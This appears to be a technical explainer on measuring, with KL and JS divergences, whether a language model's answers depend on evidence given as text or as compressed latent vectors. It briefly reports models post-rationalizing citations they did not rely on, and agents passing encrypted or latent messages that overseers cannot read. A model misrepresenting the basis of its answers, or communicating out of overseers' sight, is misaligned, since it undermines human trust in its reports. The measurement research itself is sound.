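# Measuring whether a model's answers depend on the evidence it is shown: divergence tests with text and latent context

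## What is being measured, and why is a correct answer not enough?

In a divergence test of evidence use, researchers give a language model the same question several times, change only the supporting material, and measure how much the model's probabilities over possible answers shift. In one version, they supply the material first as text and then as vectors that represent the text. Researchers studying context compression, retrieval and reasoning all use such tests, but they have no agreed name for them. They want to know whether a compressed document still gives the model the information it needs, and whether the answer depends on the document at all.

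Suppose a user gives a model a short article stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then asks for the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the article. The user deletes the article, asks again, and gets the same answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this question to discuss retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The cited answer looks the same whether the model took "Berlin" from the article or already knew it and then found a document that agreed. Deleting the article shows that the model can answer without it, but the model may still have taken its first answer from the article and only the second from memory.

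### How context changes the probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses its entire input to compute a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. It picks a token, adds it to the input and repeats the process. After "The capital of Germany is", the token "Berlin" might have a probability of 0.97, with the rest spread over "Bonn", "located" and tens of thousands of others. The user sees only the token the model picked.

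The context is whatever the model has in its input at that moment. Changing it changes the probabilities, even when the new text is irrelevant to the question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names the director of *The Dark Knight* when given only the question, but may fail to do so when an unrelated passage about medieval poetry comes first.

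Evidence (E) means the passages or reasoning text given to a model to support an answer to a question (Q), such as the article on Germany. Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer without evidence, using only its weights, the numbers set by training. The two usually agree, which makes it hard to tell which one an answer came from, so some researchers invent facts that no model can have memorized. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) take Wikipedia introductions, such as the one on the Apollo program, and replace the people, places, dates and figures with fictitious ones of the same type. The questions still require the same reasoning, but the model can't recall the changed answers from training.

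A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, such as "17 boxes of 6 make 102, less 4 broken ones makes 98". The model reads these steps as it continues writing, so they are also part of the context and can count as evidence.

### Evidence as text and as vectors

Long contexts are expensive and slow to process, and there are two broad ways to shrink them. One is hard compression, which shortens the text itself but leaves it readable to a person. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) uses two such tools, LLMLingua-2, which drops words throughout a passage without seeing the question, and Provence, which keeps or drops whole sentences.

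Soft compression replaces the text with a smaller number of learned vectors, or lists of numbers. These vectors are called soft tokens because they enter the model where the vectors for ordinary words would go, but don't match any word. *LatentPress* (2026), for example, runs the context through the bottom two layers of the model that will later read the soft tokens, then pools the result into a shorter sequence. xRAG, one of the systems that Oh, Jwa and colleagues examine in *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026), is an extreme case that turns a whole document into a single vector.

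Vectors can also come from inside the model. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, passes each token through a stack of layers, and the vector that leaves a layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. The word "bank" has a different hidden state in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. Each layer also computes a key and a value for every token. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and draws content from their values. It stores the keys and values in a key-value cache (KV cache) so that it doesn't have to process a contract again for every word it writes. Ai, He and Guo (2026) explain in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* that compression methods shrink this cache by evicting the entries of some tokens or merging several entries into one; quantization keeps every entry but stores it less precisely.

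Latent context (Z) means the soft tokens, hidden states, or cached keys and values that a model receives in place of text. Latent reasoning replaces a written chain of thought with vectors, much as soft compression replaces the text of a document. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) describes it as multi-step inference done entirely in the model's hidden states. In Coconut, one such method, the model feeds its last hidden state back to itself as the next input instead of writing a word.

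### Correctness, support, dependence and faithful explanation

An answer is correct if it is true. It is supported if the evidence shown to the model backs it up. It depends on the evidence if changing the evidence, while keeping the question fixed, changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the answer depended on. All four hold when a system works as intended, which is probably why people often check only correctness and assume the other three.

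A model can answer correctly by luck, without using the evidence it was shown. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collect questions that a model can get right from a context that does not answer them, including yes/no questions such as whether the United States will see a total eclipse this year. Suppose the context is a history of the telescope, and the model would say "no" whatever it read but claims to have relied on the passage. If "no" happens to be right, the answer is correct even though the model did not rely on the passage. Multiple choice makes it even easier to be right without using the evidence. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) describes a legal examination with three options per question, on which a model that had seen Polish legal material in training could eliminate the wrong options without consulting the statute. The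 paper therefore does not treat answer accuracy as a measure of retrieval, though it adds that this result comes from the particular model and examination and may not hold for three-option tests in general.

A document can also support a false answer. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow this by defining sufficient context as context that yields a plausible answer, true or not. Suppose a travel page names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a model learned the same mistake in training. The model answers "Sydney" with or without the page, then cites the page as its source. The definition also affects how much a text must state to support an answer. "Ali lives in Paris" does not support the answer "France", because there is a Paris in Texas, but it does if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

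The medieval poetry passage is a case of dependence without support. It has no bearing on who directed the film, yet it can push the model to a wrong name. If the model then justifies that name by referring to film credits, its explanation is false as well. The remaining combination, in which only the explanation is accurate, is less common in practice but easy to construct. For example, a model given an irrelevant passage might produce the same wrong date it would have produced without it, along with an explanation that the passage does not cover the matter and the date is a guess.

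Mixed cases are harder. In another variant from Wallat and colleagues, the model has learned that Berlin is the capital and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". They use "post-rationalization" to mean attaching citations to an answer the model already had. They consider a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. Written reasoning can similarly omit factors that affected the answer, as *State over Tokens* (2025) points out, and still read like a complete derivation.

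An answer can also depend only partly on the evidence. One question in Joren and colleagues' collection asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The context lists the actresses but not their television roles, so a model that answers correctly has to take the actress's name from the context and her role from memory. Redundancy can also hide dependence, because when two passages state the same fact, deleting one may not change the answer even though deleting both would. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) therefore removes, replaces and duplicates individual passages, and records changes in the model's confidence and choice of passages as well as its answer. A more demanding test edits the document until it supports a different answer. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence bypass" for cases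 where a model answers correctly from the original document and keeps that answer after the edit. Keeping the answer after a deletion can be excused, but keeping it after this edit can't, because the document now contains the new answer.

Authors use the word "faithful" for different things. Wallat and colleagues note that earlier work on citations used it to mean that the cited source supports the claim, which they call correctness. *KEEP-Bench* (2026) calls a compressed context faithful if it preserves every proposition in the evidence, which is a property of the text and doesn't depend on how a model reads it. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) comes closest to the causal sense that matters for divergence tests, in which the evidence or steps that a model presents as the basis of an answer do contribute to it. It requires that the reasoning and the answer take the same position or openly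 account for the change, and that inserting contrary reasoning changes the model's subsequent reasoning or its answer, but it doesn't require the answer to be accurate.

### Comparing three answer distributions

For a possible answer *a*, one model yields three probabilities, depending on what it receives with the question:

- p_E(*a*) = P(*a* | Q, E), with the evidence as text
- p_Z(*a*) = P(*a* | Q, Z), with latent context in place of the text
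- p_0(*a*) = P(*a* | Q), with no evidence

If the answer is a single token, these are next-token probabilities. For a longer answer, P is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

The basic proposal is to compare the three full distributions, not just their top answers. The distance between p_E and p_Z is the text-latent gap, and a small gap suggests that the vectors affect the model's output distribution in much the same way as the text. The distance between p_E and p_0 indicates whether the text changed that distribution at all. The usual measures are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergences, which are zero when two distributions are identical and grow as they become more different.

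In an invented example, a medical record states that a patient has no allergy to penicillin, and the model is asked whether the patient has one. With the record as text, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.98. Without the record, it gives "no" 0.70, because most people have no such allergy. With a compressed version of the record, it gives 0.72. The model correctly answers "no" all three times, so checking only its answers would not reveal a problem with the compression. But the distribution with the compressed record, p_Z, is close to the one without the record, p_0, and far from the one with the text, p_E, so the model got almost no information about this patient from the compressed vectors.

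The opposite problem arises with the capital of Germany, where p_E, p_Z and p_0 are nearly identical. The text-latent gap would be tiny even if the compressor had discarded the article. A small gap is informative only where the text made a difference, which is the main reason for measuring p_0 as well.

A large distance between p_Z and p_0 is also ambiguous, because the mere presence of extra input can shift a model's output, as it did with the poetry passage. A mismatched control addresses this by giving the model the latent context of a different example. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) uses this control for messages between models. It compares the receiver's distribution under the proper message first with its distribution under no message, and then with its distribution under a message the sender produced for a different question. Only the second comparison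 tests whether the receiver responds to what this particular message contains. Oh and colleagues caution that a model that learned to work with memory vectors may do badly when they are removed, as they are for p_0, and that this does not show it does better than a model that never had them.

Parts of the scheme are already in use. *KVDiagnosis* (2026) uses the KL divergence between predictions from a full cache and a compressed one as one of its diagnostics. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) compares a model's next-token distributions under a full-length latent message and a compressed one, giving more weight to tokens where a message reduces uncertainty relative to no message. Because the full-length reference is also latent, this does not compare latent context with text. The paper also uses the comparison as a training signal rather than an outside check.

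### Why agents make this pressing

An agent is a model that works in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the model in the company's coding tool keeps calling tools until it produces a message for the user. When a long session outgrows the space available for context, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter one that includes an encrypted item, according to Vaughan's *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026). Vaughan describes this item as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the original conversation. This is implicitly a claim about how p_Z compares with p_E, and a user cannot check it by reading the item. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since early June 2026 Codex has also encrypted the instructions that a main agent passes to its subagents. These instructions may be ordinary text rather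 than latent context, but outsiders cannot read them either.

In other systems, models exchange embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input), hidden states or KV caches instead of text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen works on such systems. Skipping the text can save time, because the sender doesn't have to write a message out and the receiver doesn't have to read it in. It can also let each message carry more information. A single token can carry at most log₂ V bits, where V is the size of the vocabulary, or about 15 to 17 bits, while Liu puts the raw capacity of one hidden state above 40,000 bits. But capacity is only an upper limit, and Zhang and Emu point out that a message can contain information without the receiver using any of it.

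Errors in such a chain may not show up where they occur. Lei and Liu describe a reader model that still answers correctly after compression has removed the evidence for its answer, which they call silent evidence loss. The reader then passes the compressed context to a second model, whose default answer is different and wrong. If the context were written notes, a person could look for the missing sentence. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* that a written chain of thought is visibly wrong when it drops a condition of the problem. But a latent state that has lost the same condition looks like any other, and the next stage of the computation still uses it.

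## How is the divergence between two answer distributions calculated?

To compare two of the distributions p_E, p_Z and p_0, an experimenter takes five steps:

1. Fix the question, the instructions and the layout of the prompt, so that only the evidence changes.
2. Run the model once per condition. The model is frozen, which means that its weights stay the same throughout.
3. Read the log-probabilities (natural logarithms of the probabilities) of the possible next tokens at the same answer position in each run.
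4. Calculate the divergence between two of the distributions.
5. Repeat this for every question in the test set and average the results.

Lei and Liu calculate the divergence for contexts they have shortened but kept as text. They put each context into the model's usual question-answering prompt, run one forward pass (one trip of the input through all the model's layers) and save the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary at the first answer position.

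The same answer position falls at different places in the text input and the compressed input. At a compression ratio of 16 to 1, a passage of 1,600 tokens becomes about 100 soft tokens, so the answer starts much earlier. Zou, Wang and Hao (2026), in *Compress What You See, Not What You Say*, compress a coding agent's older tool outputs this way and match positions by the token that comes next rather than by their place in the sequence.

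The model must also be about to answer at that position. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, compared Qwen3.6 with quantized versions of itself. On one multiple-choice test, the model began to reason even though the prompt told it to output only its final choice. Probabilities read at that point would mostly reflect how the model starts its reasoning. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which tracks how a model's expected answer shifts as it reasons, avoids this problem by appending a phrase such as "So the final answer is" before reading the next-token distribution.

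The choice of model for p_E also matters, because a model usually needs extra training before it can read soft tokens, and this training can change how it reads ordinary text. Zou and colleagues use two divergences as training losses. The first compares the original model's predictions given the full text with the retrained model's predictions given soft tokens. The second compares the two models' predictions given the same full text. The first therefore mixes the effects of compression and retraining. To measure the text-latent gap alone, p_E and p_Z should both come from the retrained model.

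### KL, JS and a worked example

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(*a*) ln [p(*a*) / q(*a*)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers *a*. The log ratio is positive where q gives an answer less probability than p does, and negative where q gives it more. Each ratio counts in proportion to p(*a*).

Suppose the evidence is a company history and the question is where the company opened its second factory. There are three candidate answers, each a single token:

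| Answer | Text, p_E | Latent context, p_Z | No evidence, p_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Milan | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Porto | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The divergence of the latent condition from the text condition is

KL(p_E ‖ p_Z) = 0.80 ln(0.80/0.60) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10)
= 0.23015 − 0.10397 − 0.03466 ≈ 0.092 nats.

A nat is the unit of natural-log probability, so a drop of 0.5 nats in an answer's log-probability means that its probability falls by a factor of about 1.65 (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026, *Confidence Without Cause*). KL divergence is an average of such changes. Suppose a forecaster loses −ln(q) points, where q is the probability they gave to the answer that turns up. If answers turn up at the rates in p_E, a forecaster who uses p_E loses 0.6129 points on average and one who uses p_Z loses 0.7044. The difference, 0.0915, is the KL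 divergence. Mirzanejad (2026), in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, uses this interpretation to point out that KL can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, because the reference is the model's own distribution.

Swapping the distributions gives KL(p_Z ‖ p_E) ≈ 0.105 nats. The two values are close here, but the directions are sensitive to different errors. KL(p_E ‖ p_Z) rises most when the text leaves an answer plausible and the latent context nearly rules it out. KL(p_Z ‖ p_E) rises most when the latent context makes plausible an answer that the text had nearly ruled out, for instance because the vectors have lost a "not". If p_Z were (0.84, 0.159, 0.001), with almost no probability on Porto, KL(p_E ‖ p_Z) would be 0.148 nats and KL(p_Z ‖ p_E) only 0.046. KL(p ‖ q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to an answer that has nonzero probability under p.

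The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence treats both distributions alike. It compares each one with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2, and averages the results:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

In the example, m is (0.70, 0.225, 0.075), the two KL terms are 0.0257 and 0.0226, and JS(p_E, p_Z) is about 0.024 nats. Each probability in p or q is at most twice the corresponding probability in m, so each KL term is at most ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

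KL(p_E ‖ p_0), the effect of the text itself, is about 0.535 nats, nearly six times the text-latent gap of 0.092 nats, so the latent context moves the model much of the way from its default to the answer it gives with the text. KL divergences don't add up like distances along a line. KL(p_Z ‖ p_0) is 0.193 nats, and adding 0.092 gives 0.285, just over half of 0.535. Dividing 0.092 by 0.535 therefore doesn't show that compression lost 17% of the information.

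For small changes, KL behaves like a squared error. *PAIR* (2026), which uses the average KL from a full-context model to weight two approximations of that model, derives this from the logits. If the latent context changes the logits slightly, KL(p_E ‖ p_Z) is approximately half the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its probability in p_E. In the factory example, this gives 0.077 nats, compared with the exact value of 0.092. Halving all the logit changes would cut the divergence to about a quarter. Adding the same amount to every logit would have no effect, and even a large change to the logit of a very unlikely token may barely change the divergence.

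### Averaging over questions

A few questions can dominate an average KL. Suppose a model is almost certain of one answer with the text (0.999) and of another with the latent context. If the first answer has a probability of 0.001 with the latent context, KL(p_E ‖ p_Z) is 6.9 nats. If it has a probability of 0.00001, KL is 11.5 nats. The model switches answers almost completely in both cases, and JS is about 0.69 nats in both. With 99 other questions at 0.02 nats each, this question raises the average KL from 0.02 to 0.09 nats in the first case and 0.13 in the second.

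Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) met a related problem when they used KL to study written reasoning in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They trained a model to repair code until it was nearly certain of its answers. Its KL values then depended strongly on its certainty, but did not rise or fall steadily with it. They attribute the large values partly to the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions. Reporting a median beside the mean helps with outliers, but doesn't help if most of the distributions are peaked. Nikolić and colleagues also calculate the 90th and 99th percentiles.

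When answers have several tokens, the average also depends on whether each token or each question counts as one observation. Nikolić and colleagues pool all answer tokens from all prompts, so a 200-token answer counts forty times as much as a five-token one. Averaging over the tokens within each question first, then across questions, gives every question the same weight.

### One token or the whole answer

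Measuring the divergence at only the first token takes the least compute, but the difference may come later. Suppose the possible answers are "New York", "New Delhi" and "London". With either the text or the latent context, the model gives "New" a probability of 0.9 and "London" 0.1. After "New", it gives "York" 0.95 with the text but only 0.5 with the latent context, and "Delhi" gets the rest. The divergence at the first token is zero, even though the model strongly favors New York over New Delhi with the text and gives them equal probability with the latent context.

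The chain rule of KL extends the measure to the whole answer. It adds up the KL at each token position, averaged over the beginnings of answers that the reference distribution would produce:

KL(whole answer) = Σ_t E[ KL( p_E(next token | first *t* − 1 tokens) ‖ p_Z(next token | the same tokens) ) ].

Here E[ ] means the average over answers drawn from the text condition. The second token contributes 0.495 nats if the first was "New" and nothing if it was "London". The whole-answer divergence is therefore 0.9 × 0.495, or 0.445 nats. The KL formula gives the same value for the three complete answers.

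In practice, experimenters often use teacher forcing, which means feeding the tokens of a fixed answer to the model and reading off their probabilities. Because the model doesn't sample any tokens, the result doesn't depend on the sampling temperature or the random seed. Mishra and colleagues do this with physics problems that contain an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about an object's kinetic energy. The model answered that question correctly, with 36.0 J, whatever the area. But when the area rose from 10 to 80 square metres, the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats, which cut its probability to little more than a third of its earlier value. Mishra and colleagues score only the correct answer, whereas a divergence uses the full distribution at each position.

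Teacher forcing on "New York" gives 0 nats at the first token and 0.495 at the second, for a total of 0.495 and a mean of 0.247 per token. The whole-answer value was 0.445 and the first-token value was 0, so the same pair of conditions gives four different values. A published divergence is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which of these it reports.

With free generation, the model generates a separate answer under each condition. If it generates "York" in one run and "Delhi" in the other, later tokens depend on different prefixes as well as different evidence, and the divergence at those positions reflects both. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* allows this for code, where it samples 16 tokens at each comparison point and averages JS over the 16 positions, only the first of which is free of sampling noise. For mathematics, it uses a single token.

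A shared prefix can also show how an error develops. *CASK* (2026), a paper on compressing the KV cache during long reasoning, records an answer produced with the full cache, then replays it token by token with the compressed cache. The replay shows where the compressed run would first have picked a different token, and how much probability it gives the recorded tokens afterwards. Two compression methods may have the same early mismatch, after which one keeps giving the recorded tokens high probability while the other deteriorates quickly. Grading only the final answer as right or wrong would miss this difference. But because the replay continues from the recorded tokens after every mismatch, it can't show where the model would have ended up on its own.

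The exact KL between whole-answer distributions usually can't be calculated, because it requires a sum over every possible string. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares ways to estimate it. The simplest is to sample answers from the reference distribution and average the log ratio of their probabilities. This is correct on average but noisy, and it can even give a negative number. In the factory example, the exact KL is 0.092, but a single sampled answer gives +0.288 if it is Lyon and −0.693 if it is Milan or Porto. After 100 samples, the standard error is still 0.039. Amini and colleagues also sample answers, but at each position they calculate the exact KL over the vocabulary, given the sampled text so far, and add up the results. They prove that this method is also correct on average and never noisier than the simple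 one. When they compared a small language model before and after fine-tuning on film reviews, this method gave the most stable estimates of those they tried.

The JS divergence between whole answers can't be calculated with an equally simple sum over tokens. It can't exceed ln 2, but per-token JS values can easily add up to more. Their mean is still a usable score, though it isn't the JS divergence between whole answers.

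### Which tokens to count

Qwen3.6 has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, and Nikolić and colleagues estimate that storing one full distribution takes about 485 kilobytes, compared with 480 bytes for the 60 most likely tokens. For a million answer tokens, that is roughly 500 gigabytes compared with less than half a gigabyte. They also argue that the unlikely tokens don't affect what the model would generate. That argument is reasonable for choosing a quantized model but less convincing for a test of evidence use, where the relevant changes may not reach the generated answer.

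Zou and colleagues keep the 64 most likely tokens from the text condition, merge all the others into one bucket, and calculate KL as if the bucket were a single token. Before they apply safeguards against numerical problems, the result is a lower bound on the full KL, because merging tokens can't increase KL. If only Lyon has its own entry in the factory example, the bucket has probability 0.20 with the text and 0.40 with the latent context, and KL is still 0.092. Merging doesn't change KL here because Milan is three times as likely as Porto in both conditions. But if p_Z were (0.80, 0.05, 0.15), the bucket would have probability 0.20 in both conditions, and the calculated KL would be zero even though the full KL is 0.110.

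This error was small when Zou and colleagues measured it with 32 tokens. KL from text to latent context was within 0.1% of the exact value, while KL in the opposite direction was 3.5% to 4.2% too low. The opposite direction gives more weight to tokens that only the latent context makes likely, and the kept tokens can miss these because they are the likely ones in the text condition. The shortfall in this direction roughly halved each time the number of kept tokens doubled.

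The alternative is to drop the remaining tokens and rescale the kept probabilities so that they sum to one. With Lyon and Milan alone, KL(p_E ‖ p_Z) falls from 0.092 to 0.079 nats. In other cases rescaling raises it, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Another problem arises when each condition has its own list of likely tokens and a token appears on only one of them. In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measure how the next-token distribution moves from one step of a model's reasoning to the next, and they treat the missing probability as zero. JS can handle this, but KL would be infinite. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* instead gives a missing token half the smallest probability on the list. Nikolić and colleagues, who use KL, set its log-probability to −10. A token with a rescaled probability of 0.15 in the reference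 then adds about 1.2 nats if it is missing from the other list. With a floor of −5 it would add less than 0.5, so the choice of floor can affect the divergence more than the evidence does.

For multiple-choice questions, an experimenter may keep only the option letters and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. This removes irrelevant differences in wording, but it also hides any change in how likely the model is to choose an option at all. Suppose the options have a total probability of 0.99 with the text and 0.30 with the latent context, because the model is now more likely to begin with "I don't know". If the proportions among the options stay the same, the restricted divergence is zero. Adding one category for all other responses raises it to 1.14 nats.

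### Softmax temperature

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 beforehand flattens the distribution. At temperature 2, the probability of Lyon drops from 0.80 to 0.59 with the text and from 0.60 to 0.47 with the latent context, and KL(p_E ‖ p_Z) falls from 0.092 to 0.030 nats. The divergence falls even though the model and the evidence are unchanged, so divergences calculated at different temperatures aren't comparable.

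A higher temperature also gives unlikely tokens more weight. Lei and Liu tested whether JS is higher after deleting a key sentence than after deleting an equally long but unimportant one, when the answer stays the same. Raising the temperature from 1 to 16 made this true more often in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 4.1 to 20.6 percentage points, but in four of them it made JS worse at detecting that the answer had changed. They explain this by splitting JS into a change in the model's overall confidence and a change in the pattern of its preferences. No single temperature is therefore best, and an experimenter who picks one after seeing the results can make the measure look better than it is.

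### Access and cost

The table shows the total number of runs of the reader, the model that answers the question, across p_E, p_Z and p_0. N is the number of tokens in an answer, and M is the number of sampled answers.

| Measurement | Access to the model's outputs | Reader passes per question |
|---|---|---|
| First token, full vocabulary | All logits at one position | 3 |
| First token, top K | The K highest log-probabilities | 3 |
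| Fixed answer, teacher forcing | Distributions at positions within a supplied answer | 3 |
| Free generation | Distributions for each generated token | 3N |
| Whole-answer KL from samples | Both kinds of distribution above | MN + 2M |

Teacher forcing a whole answer takes no more passes than scoring a single token, because a transformer processes all the tokens of a supplied answer in parallel. Generation takes one pass per token, although the KV cache greatly reduces the compute for each pass after the first. In the last row, the model generates M answers with the text and then processes each one again under the other two conditions. If the model generates the fixed answer in the third row, that adds N passes.

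A mismatched control adds one reader pass per question, and soft compression also requires running the compressor. The control can reuse the latent context of another question, so 1,000 questions with one-token answers require 4,000 reader passes and 1,000 compressor runs. Lei and Liu measured about 30 milliseconds per pass for their smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. At that speed, the reader passes would take about two minutes.

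Access to the model is often harder to get than computing time. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* reports that commercial-style interfaces usually return at most 20 log-probabilities per position, which is enough to calculate a truncated JS but not one over the full vocabulary. A text-only interface can supply p_E and p_0 and can be used to test hard compression, but it does not accept soft tokens or a modified cache. To measure the text-latent gap, experimenters generally have to run the model on their own hardware or rely on the provider to measure it.

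## Do models use evidence that is given as plain text?

A small text-latent gap is informative only where the text itself made a difference, so researchers first need to know whether it did.

### Predictions with and without context

The English word "they" becomes "ils" or "elles" in French, and sometimes only an earlier sentence shows which is right. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, used KL divergence to find the words in a translation that depend on such context. They had a model translate a sentence with the earlier sentences in its input, then fed it the same translation without the earlier sentences and calculated the KL divergence between its two predictions for each token. They compared the tokens with unusually high KL to the words human annotators had marked as context-dependent. KL did as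 well as or better than measures that use only the probability of the chosen word.

Many correct translations did not need the context. In examples from subtitles, one model translated the ambiguous pronoun correctly 83% of the time when given the context. It got 58% of the examples right only when it had the context. It got the other 25% right even without it, because its default, such as the masculine form, happened to be correct. Context could also cause errors. A model translated the sports score "26-00" as "26:00" because an earlier sentence gave a time as "10:00".

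Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, turned the comparison into a score for each context. The persuasion score of a context *c* for a question *q* is

persuasion(*c*, *q*) = KL( P(A | *c*, *q*) ‖ P(A | *q*) ),

where P(A | *q*) is the average of the answer distributions over all the contexts under consideration. The average persuasion score over those contexts is the question's susceptibility. It equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. Suppose there are two equally likely contexts, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with one and 0.1 with the other. The average is 0.5, each context has a persuasion score of 0.37 nats, and the susceptibility is also 0.37. It would be ln 2, or 0.69, if each context settled the answer completely.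 P(A | *q*) can differ from p_0, because a model that sees no context may favor an answer that most of the contexts contradict.

Du and colleagues tested six models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on 122 types of fact, such as a country's official language. With open-ended questions, contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were significantly more persuasive than contexts that didn't for at least 95% of the types. One model was significantly less susceptible on real subjects than on invented ones for 73 of the 122 types, as expected if it had learned something about the real ones. But a high persuasion score did not always mean that the model gave the context's answer. With open-ended questions, contexts whose answer the model gave scored significantly higher than contexts whose answer it didn't give for only 59% of the types, and with yes/no questions for only 34%.

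*RePCS* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of divergence to detect memorized answers. It calculates KL from the distribution with retrieved passages to the one without, and flags an answer as memorized if the result is below a threshold. On one benchmark, this reached an AUROC of 0.918. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A low KL doesn't prove that the model answered from memory, though. The method would flag the answer "Berlin" even if the model had taken it from the article on Germany.

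Le and colleagues also state that KL can't exceed η²/(2(1 − η)) if the passages contribute only a small share η of the final distribution, but this is false in general. Suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 0.01 from memory and would give it a probability of 1 from the passages alone. With η = 0.1, the probability rises to 0.109 and KL is 0.167 nats, thirty times the stated limit of 0.0056. A small contribution from the passages can therefore produce a large divergence when the answer had a very low probability from memory.

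*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) replaces the retrieved documents with those of another question instead of removing them, which is a mismatched control in text. It compares the 100 most likely tokens under each condition, using a distance that accounts for token similarity. By default, this equals half the squared distance between the average token embeddings, with each embedding first scaled to length one. If all the probability moves from "Lyon" to "Lyons", and the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the distance is 0.1. If it moves to "Milan" instead, with a similarity of 0.3, the distance is 0.7. The JS divergence would be ln 2 in both cases. However, two quite different distributions have a distance of zero if their average embeddings are the same.

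Yeh and colleagues combine this distance with a measure of how late in the model's layers its prediction forms, which they treat as a sign of parametric knowledge. The combined score detects hallucinations, meaning content that the documents don't support. Its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.86 on one dataset and 0.92 to 0.99 on another, and the choice of random documents made almost no difference. It often missed errors in summaries. Most of a summary usually follows the documents, so one false sentence barely changes the average over its tokens. Lei and Liu use the combined score as a baseline for SELD.

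### Four conditions for each question

If a model answers badly when given a long document, the evidence may have been missing, hard to find or hard to use. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) separates these possibilities by asking a model each question under four conditions: with no evidence, with the full context including its irrelevant passages, with a few passages picked by a search tool, and with only the passages that annotators marked as supporting the answer. The instructions and scoring stay the same.

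| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| No evidence, by itself | What the model can answer from memory or by guessing |
| Isolated evidence minus no evidence | How much the evidence can help this model |
| Full context minus no evidence | How much the evidence helps inside a long text |
| Isolated evidence minus full context | What the model loses when it has to find the evidence |
| Isolated evidence minus retrieved passages | What the model loses when a search tool picks the passages |

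Xia tested five models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, and collected 18,000 answers. Two of the three datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, require the model to combine facts from several passages. The third is synthetic, and the models could answer almost none of its questions without evidence. The table shows the lowest and highest F1 scores among the five models. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

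| Dataset | No evidence | Full context | Retrieved | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.00–0.02 | 0.51–0.73 | 0.85–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 0.24–0.35 | 0.65–0.74 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.76–0.83 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.19–0.31 | 0.47–0.63 | 0.36–0.41 | 0.73–0.80 |

Text clearly moves the answers in all three datasets. On HotpotQA, though, a third or more of the full-context score was already there without any evidence. Xia therefore also reports the share of the possible improvement that a condition recovers:

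(score in the condition − score with no evidence) / (score with isolated evidence − score with no evidence).

For Qwen2.5-14B on HotpotQA, the share calculated from the overall scores is (0.733 − 0.241) / (0.767 − 0.241), or 0.94, for the full context and 0.66 for the retrieved passages. Xia calculates the share for groups of similar questions and averages the groups, which gives 0.91 and 0.64. The search tool appears to have left out passages the model needed. With a stronger search method and 16 chunks of text instead of three, the retrieved score rose from 0.590 to 0.663, still below the full-context score of 0.733.

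The share is meaningless if isolated evidence doesn't improve the score. For Qwen2.5-14B, this happened in 9 of the 38 HotpotQA groups, all made up of comparison questions. The model scored 0.698 on these both with no evidence and with isolated evidence. Xia excludes such groups from the average but still reports the ordinary scores for all questions. A text-latent comparison needs similar treatment for questions where p_E and p_0 agree.

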